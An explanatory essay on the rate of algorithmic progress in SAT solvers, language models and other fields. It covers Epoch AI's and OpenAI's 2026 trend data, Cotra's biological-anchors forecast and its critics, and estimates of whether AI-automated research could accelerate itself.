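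Real SAT problems can behave like this. Solvers from 1994, 1996 and 1998 each ran for more than 3,000 seconds without solving 2dlx__bug005, a problem in João Marques-Silva's collection. A 2001 solver took 2.9 seconds. For an engineer who needed the answer, the problem went from impractical to easy in three years, although the time limit on the runs hides any earlier gains.

An average can combine gains with losses. Grace found that solving times for the quicker problems of each random type fell by an average of 22% over two years. But the types that had taken less than a second became 57% slower, while those that had taken more than 100 seconds became 88% faster. Few problems appeared in more than two competitions, so she couldn't tell whether some problems improve consistently or all improve occasionally.

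### Reasoning models and the break of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested directly whether old trends predicted later results. The study, published in April, used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks
- the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, as measured by the nonprofit evaluator METR
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
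- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early results and checked how well each predicted the next six months. They then added the next result and repeated the test. They also varied how they selected models, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines described it best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate.

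The acceleration may not be general, because the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics. In those fields, a computer can check the answers and developers can automatically reward a model for correct ones. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

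Epoch AI's study can't show how much of the acceleration came from algorithms and how much from compute, because several changes happened within a few months of each other. Developers began to use more compute to run models, gave them more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), and taught them to reason in writing.

The industry's combined trend may also hide separate jumps at individual companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), looked at the Epoch index company by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and because its models led the field at the time, the industry's trend followed OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Some observers attribute this to AI coding agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suggests it could be the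 same reasoning method reaching a second company a year later. The data for single companies are sparse, but if this is right, the two doublings don't mean that progress as a whole became four times as fast.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. Pachocki proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss in shared safety standards.

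In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next token rises by 17% a year, compared with 2% before.

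Extending the old line from February would have predicted a fall in loss of about 0.017 over the next nine months. On the new line, loss fell by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. That puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of the old trend, a gap similar to the one in chess in 2008. Chess ratings jumped only once, whereas this gap would grow by another six years for every year the new rate lasted.

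The change is more striking because, under scaling laws, loss falls by a smaller amount each time compute grows by the same factor. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) has to grow at least seven times as fast. If effective compute had been growing 1.5-fold a year, it would now have to grow about 18-fold. OpenAI could have reached the same loss with 6 times as much compute and methods 3 times as efficient, or with 3 times as much compute and methods 6 times as efficient.

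The old trend may also have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity took effect within months. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. If it is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either the old trend or the new one. That average is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one.

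Part of the break could come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens give a model more to predict at each step, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the whole curve's shape was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that the test text was small. That text is also all computer code, so developers could lower the loss by training on more code without making the model better at predicting other text.

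Loss and capability also broke from their trends at different times. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising faster in 2024, while its loss was almost flat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 for capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which adds Anthropic's own loss curve, also argues that loss misses some gains in capability. The trend in any one measure therefore can't establish whether AI progress as a whole was steady or sped up.

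OpenAI's chart plots each model's loss against its date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same results plotted against training compute. If the new models lay on the same curve as the old ones, extra compute would explain the faster fall in loss. If they lay below it, OpenAI must have found better methods or better training text, and separating those two would take another experiment.

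## Can these trends be extended to general AI?

Anyone forecasting when AI will match people at most kinds of work has to guess how quickly better algorithms will reduce the compute required. Nobody can measure that rate directly because no such system exists yet, so forecasters use rates from image classification, integer programming and other tasks that both old and new programs can do.

### Cotra's halving times

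The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on the risks of AI. TAI means transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra compared two quantities for each future year:

compute needed = compute needed with 2020 methods / gain from algorithms since 2020

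compute affordable = largest training budget × computation per dollar

In her model, developers can build TAI once they can afford the compute it needs. For the amount needed with 2020 methods, she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest starts from the computation a human brain does while growing up, and the highest from the computation of every animal brain in the history of evolution. Three others imagine training a network comparable to the brain, and differ in how long the network works on a task before it finds out how well it did. Each anchor had its own halving time and its own limit on how far algorithms could reduce the compute:

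| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Halving time | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Brain-like network, short tasks | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Network the size of the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-like network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-like network, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
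| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reprints her reasoning. She started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image classification and a halving time of 13 months for commercial MILP solvers between 1996 and 2017. She hadn't examined Grace's survey in detail, but Paul Christiano told her it suggested 13 to 36 months.

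Cotra then lengthened these times using her own judgment. Researchers had been working on narrow problems with clear benchmarks, where they could improve performance directly. Nobody could do that for TAI, so progress would have to come from methods developed for other tasks. TAI might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to want different numbers.

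The choice of halving time matters a great deal over a decade. A halving time of 2.5 years gives four halvings, so compute needs fall 16-fold. The eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues later estimated for language models gives 15 halvings, so compute needs fall about 33,000-fold.

One of Cotra's limits is a 100-fold reduction, or 6.6 halvings. At eight months per halving, algorithms would reach it in less than four and a half years. The 33,000-fold reduction exceeds every limit in the table except the one for evolution. A forecaster who adopts the faster rate therefore also has to decide how much room for improvement is left, which past trends don't show.

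### How the forecast has fared

Alexander's earlier summary, *Biological Anchors*, gives the model's results as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her own estimates to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15%), 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

Her main reason was that she had set the bar too high by picturing a system that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, including scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could quickly develop the rest. She also stopped treating algorithmic progress as a trend that continues by itself. If AI products made money, companies would invest more in research, and algorithms would improve faster.

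In this kind of model, a better algorithm can push the forecast later, as happened in one of Cotra's updates. Chinchilla's rule lets developers reach a given loss with less compute by training smaller networks on more text. But Cotra had fixed the size of the network from estimates of the brain, so the rule meant that TAI would need more data than she had thought. Some readers objected that a discovery that reduces the compute needed for training shouldn't delay the forecast.

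Alexander's 2026 article draws on a comparison by John Crox between the forecasters' assumptions and Epoch AI's later data. Cotra, and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Physical compute alone grew that fast, and effective compute grew 10.7-fold. The largest error was in algorithms, which the forecasters expected to improve about 1.3-fold a year and which Epoch AI put at 3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for about 77% of the shortfall:

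log(3 / 1.3) / log(10.7 / 3.6) = 77%

For example, if TAI would take 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, effective compute has to grow 10¹¹-fold from the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3. That would take 20 years, until 2040, at 3.6-fold a year, or 11 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than 2040 partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030.

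Alexander blames the error on AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target, but Erdil and Besiroglu's equation gives a halving time of under eight months even at that accuracy. Cotra's own adjustment also contributed to the error. Without it, a 16-month halving time would have given 1.7-fold progress a year, closing about 30% of the gap between 1.3-fold and 3-fold on a logarithmic scale.

The 3-fold rate isn't a reliable basis for the next forecast either. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the algorithmic progress came from the Transformer's advantage growing with scale, progress should slow when compute grows more slowly.

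Later forecasters have mostly kept Cotra's framework and changed the anchors. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* bases its estimate on scaling laws instead of the brain, and lets users set their own rate of algorithmic progress. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute reaching that point would take.

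### Can a trend predict an unknown method?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects Cotra's approach rather than her numbers. He argues that the arrival date of general AI depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much hardware a general AI would take at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. A halving time measures how quickly the compute needed for a known result falls. But the first general AI may come from an undiscovered method that uses compute differently. In that case, the compute needed with 2020 methods is the wrong starting point for a forecast based on halving times.

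He tests the idea against past results. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every two to three years, methods from before the Transformer should have matched GPT-2 with only about twice its compute. At that rate, Go programs using 2006 methods should have played at professional level with 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo.

Evidence from both fields supports him. Faster processors did little for Go programs in the years before 2006, and even a small LSTM needed about 15 times as much compute as a modern Transformer.

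A harder problem for Cotra is that a halving time may not exist. More hardware could make up for the chess program Fritz's old methods at the 1995 level of play, but not at the 2015 level. If general AI is as far beyond today's methods as modern chess was beyond Fritz, no amount of compute would be enough until someone found a better method. Cotra allowed for this by putting the chance that 2020 methods would succeed with a large but not astronomical amount of compute at only 80%, which was also a judgment.

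Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the model in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He treats its date for TAI as a soft upper limit, because once developers can afford to build TAI by brute force, they will probably do so or use a cheaper method found in the meantime. An unknown method would then bring TAI earlier than the forecast, so the forecaster doesn't need to know what it is. Karnofsky also thought it overconfident to expect a new approach to dominate by 2040, since deep learning had led the field for almost a decade.

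Yudkowsky had anticipated the first argument, noting that the upper limit holds only if brute force would work at all. He suspected that the exact GPT design would level off at about what people then expected of GPT-4. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3. This makes the upper limit more believable, though it doesn't strictly refute him, because developers also changed the design and added reinforcement learning.

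Christiano's more general reply, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is that before people build something with a huge impact, they usually build a slightly worse version. A new method tends to start out only slightly better than the old one and improve as many people work on it. A broad measure of progress can therefore rise steadily through several changes of method, and extending it already allows for inventions that nobody can name yet.

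Hiroshi Yamashita's 2011 forecast for Go, which extended the trend in playing strength, was only about a year too early, even though AlphaGo used neural networks that none of the programs behind the trend had used. But Yamashita was partly lucky, because progress slowed after his forecast and then jumped.

Yudkowsky's own example turned out to fit Christiano's view. To show how a new technique might upset Cotra's calculation, he described mixture-of-experts models, which he didn't expect to succeed. They are now common, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that they reduce training compute about twofold. That is less than a year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

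Alexander concludes that no change since 2020 has been large enough to break the measurements in the way Yudkowsky expected. Reasoning models came closest. Epoch AI could still place them on its existing scales, but they improved two to three times as fast as other models, so extending the old trend would have underestimated progress. Alexander also points out that Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. Yudkowsky had argued that general AI would arrive before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed sooner or someone would find something better.

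One of Yudkowsky's complaints is that people can look through many graphs after the fact and choose one that stayed straight. This is difficult to settle with any record of past trends, because a fair test has to use a trend that forecasters picked beforehand. Yamashita's forecast passes that test, while Cotra's halving time fails it, although the compute trends she relied on did well.

### Do gains on narrow tasks carry over?

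Many of the inventions behind the speedups in earlier sections do not help with other kinds of problems. Null-move pruning helps with games like chess, and cutting planes help when some quantities must be whole numbers, but neither improves a language model.

Some methods are useful outside the field they were developed for. Wu traced a reduction in training compute to six groups of changes in KataGo, and the four groups that don't depend on the rules of Go account for 58% of it on a logarithmic scale. Researchers designed the Transformer for translation, and it later became the basis of leading image classifiers such as ViT-e. Broadly useful methods like these probably matter more for general AI than the overall progress in a narrow field.

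A forecaster could use a narrow field to estimate how quickly algorithms improve when people work hard on them, even if none of the inventions carry over to general AI. But the rate varies widely between fields. LP solvers became 9 times faster in 20 years, so their solving time halved every 6.3 years, while the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance is estimated to halve every eight months. Over ten years, the first rate implies a 3-fold reduction and the second a 33,000-fold reduction.

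Cotra expected progress towards general ability to be slower than progress on benchmarks. Estimates since 2020 show faster progress than hers, but they don't disprove her expectation because they also come from benchmarks and from loss on fixed collections of text. Gains also vary widely between types of task. *Redwood Research's AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that AI can complete software tasks about 20 times as long as those in METR's tests when the work needs no new ideas and is easy and cheap to check. The AI safety organisation had expected a ratio of about 4.

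Developers can train models automatically on tasks whose results are easy to check, so progress should be fastest there. Much of the work a general AI would have to do is harder to check. Even within the same model, performance on one kind of task can therefore improve much faster than on others.

### Returns to research effort

Progress in algorithms can also be steady only because research effort is growing. A forecaster has some reason to extrapolate a steady trend if the number of researchers has stayed the same. But if that number has to double every year to keep up the pace, progress will probably slow when hiring does.

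Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe this with an equation from the economist Charles Jones, the same one that Whitfill and colleagues applied to experimental compute:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here I can be any measure of research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. As before, A is the efficiency of algorithms and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The returns to research effort are

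r = λ / β

When research input grows steadily, A ends up growing r times as fast.

Suppose that λ and β are both 1, and that research input and efficiency have each been doubling every two years. If research input then stops growing, the next doubling of efficiency takes 2.9 years, the one after that 5.8 years and the third 11.5 years, because the same number of researchers are working on harder problems. After ten years, algorithms are 4.5 times as efficient, compared with 32 times if the old trend had continued.

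AI companies' staff has been growing 2- to 3-fold a year, which can't continue indefinitely. At 2.5-fold, a company with 1,000 employees would have more than nine million in ten years. Once hiring slows, only AI itself could keep research input growing as fast.

### Estimates for five fields

Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish. They measured research input by the number of tests that volunteers' computers ran each day, and used 255 measurements of the engine's strength between 2013 and 2024. Their estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so it could easily be 1. The data gave some evidence that more testing speeds up progress (p = 0.004). But developers may also run more tests when the work looks promising, and Erdil and colleagues could not correct for that.

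The result depends on how Elo points are converted into efficiency. The estimate uses 99 points per doubling. Hippke found only 63 points per doubling for Stockfish 3, which would make the same rating gain worth more compute and raise r to about 1.3. In very short games, where extra speed adds more points, a doubling adds about 146 points, and r falls to about 0.56. The uncertainty about the conversion is larger than the standard error.

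For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had just one long-run rate of progress each. They measured research input by the number of authors publishing on the subject and combined this with deliberately vague starting assumptions. The growth in authors in this table follows from their simplest calculation, which divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Growth in authors per year | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
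|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 89% | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 11 months | 58% | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 9% | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

The fastest progress came with the fastest growth in research. Each year, computer vision needed less compute to reach the same performance, but the number of authors nearly doubled, so its trend is the riskiest to extend. Progress in LP was slow, but it needed far less growth in effort. Part of the contrast comes from how Erdil and colleagues counted authors. For vision, they included only papers that also involved deep learning, a field that started small. A wider count would have grown more slowly and produced a higher estimate of r.

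SAT has the highest estimate and perhaps the weakest evidence. Erdil and colleagues inferred its two-year doubling time from the usual pace of Moore's law and the conclusion by Fichte and colleagues that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. The swap test behind that conclusion counted solved problems instead of measuring a speedup, and its pooled results were tied. For vision, the nine-month doubling time has an interval of 4 to 25 months. At 25 months, the simplest calculation gives an r of only about 0.5.

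None of the four estimates counts the compute that researchers used for experiments. A reader who replied to Yudkowsky's essay argued that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour spent on AI has grown by only a few. The reader also argued that much software progress came from having more compute for experiments. If so, total research input grew faster than the number of authors, and the true r for vision and reinforcement learning is lower than in the table.

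More years of smooth data wouldn't necessarily help separate λ from β. Erdil and colleagues also examined 67 annual figures for US productivity. Productivity and the number of researchers had risen so closely together that the figures were only as useful for this purpose as about three independent ones. The data couldn't even rule out that research had no effect. In language models, staff, compute and algorithms have also grown together, over a much shorter period.

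### Could AI speed up its own improvement on existing chips?

The value of r matters most if AI can do the research itself. Suppose AI has replaced human researchers, and the number of chips stays fixed. Algorithms that are twice as efficient then let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research input I grows in proportion to A. Replacing I with A in Jones's equation gives

growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ − β)

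If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and each improvement makes the next come sooner. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows.

The middle estimates for vision were λ = 1.41 and β = 0.985, which would make each doubling of efficiency take about 25% less time than the last. If the first doubling took a year, an infinite number of further doublings would take less than three more years in total, so returns would have to fall at some point. The Stockfish estimates would instead make each doubling take about 6% longer than the last.

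In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that the available estimates make an r above 1 plausible, so AI that fully automates AI research could improve faster and faster without new hardware. Chip factories take years to build, but a company can copy new software as soon as it is finished, so this acceleration could be much quicker than one that relied on better hardware.

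The estimates they rely on come from research by people with growing amounts of compute. In the feedback loop, AI labour would grow enormously while the chips for experiments stayed the same. Economists often describe such a combination with this formula, written here with equal weight on labour and compute:

research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, which measures how well labour can replace compute, is 1 / (1 − ρ). If labour and compute both start at 1 and labour then grows without limit, research speeds up by at most these factors:

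| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A small change in the elasticity turns a modest speedup into an enormous one. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of it, about zero and 2.58, are at opposite ends of the table, so their data can't settle the argument.

Davidson replied to the compute argument later in 2025. He thought estimates from ordinary industries were a poor guide to what would happen with vastly more and better researchers. He argued that AI researchers could design more informative experiments, stop unpromising ones early and run more of them at small scale. Better algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments on a model of any given ability.

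That last point is weaker if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, because each experiment then needs more compute as the models grow. A company with a fixed supply of chips might also gain less from a new invention, since part of the Transformer's measured benefit came from later growth in compute.

New models also take time to train. Even if AI systems doing research found a better method in an hour, a company might need weeks or months to train their successors with it, unless the improvement worked on existing models or made training much shorter. Training time therefore limits how fast each round of improvement can be, but successive rounds may or may not get faster within that limit.

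### How much AI research does AI do now?

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would speed up by at most 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35-fold. The gain could be smaller, because supervision takes time. It could be larger, because AI might speed up the remaining 74% or do work that nobody would otherwise have done.

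In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI measured how often its AI agents succeeded at individual tasks that researchers had given them. The agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but in only 25% when writing code to serve models to users.

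The 46% is a success rate, not a share of OpenAI's research. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and they may now be giving them harder ones. The variation in success between kinds of task matters as much as the average, because the work that agents can't do may come to limit how fast research proceeds.

AI labour also uses compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The actual cost to OpenAI is presumably lower, but on fixed hardware, a company would have to divide its chips between running agents and running experiments.

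Redwood Research expected progress in 2026 to be faster than in 2025, partly because AI had become more useful for AI research. Neither company's figures show how much faster algorithms improved as a result. To find out, the companies would have to give similar research teams, with and without AI agents, the same compute for experiments and compare how much each team reduced the cost of training a model.
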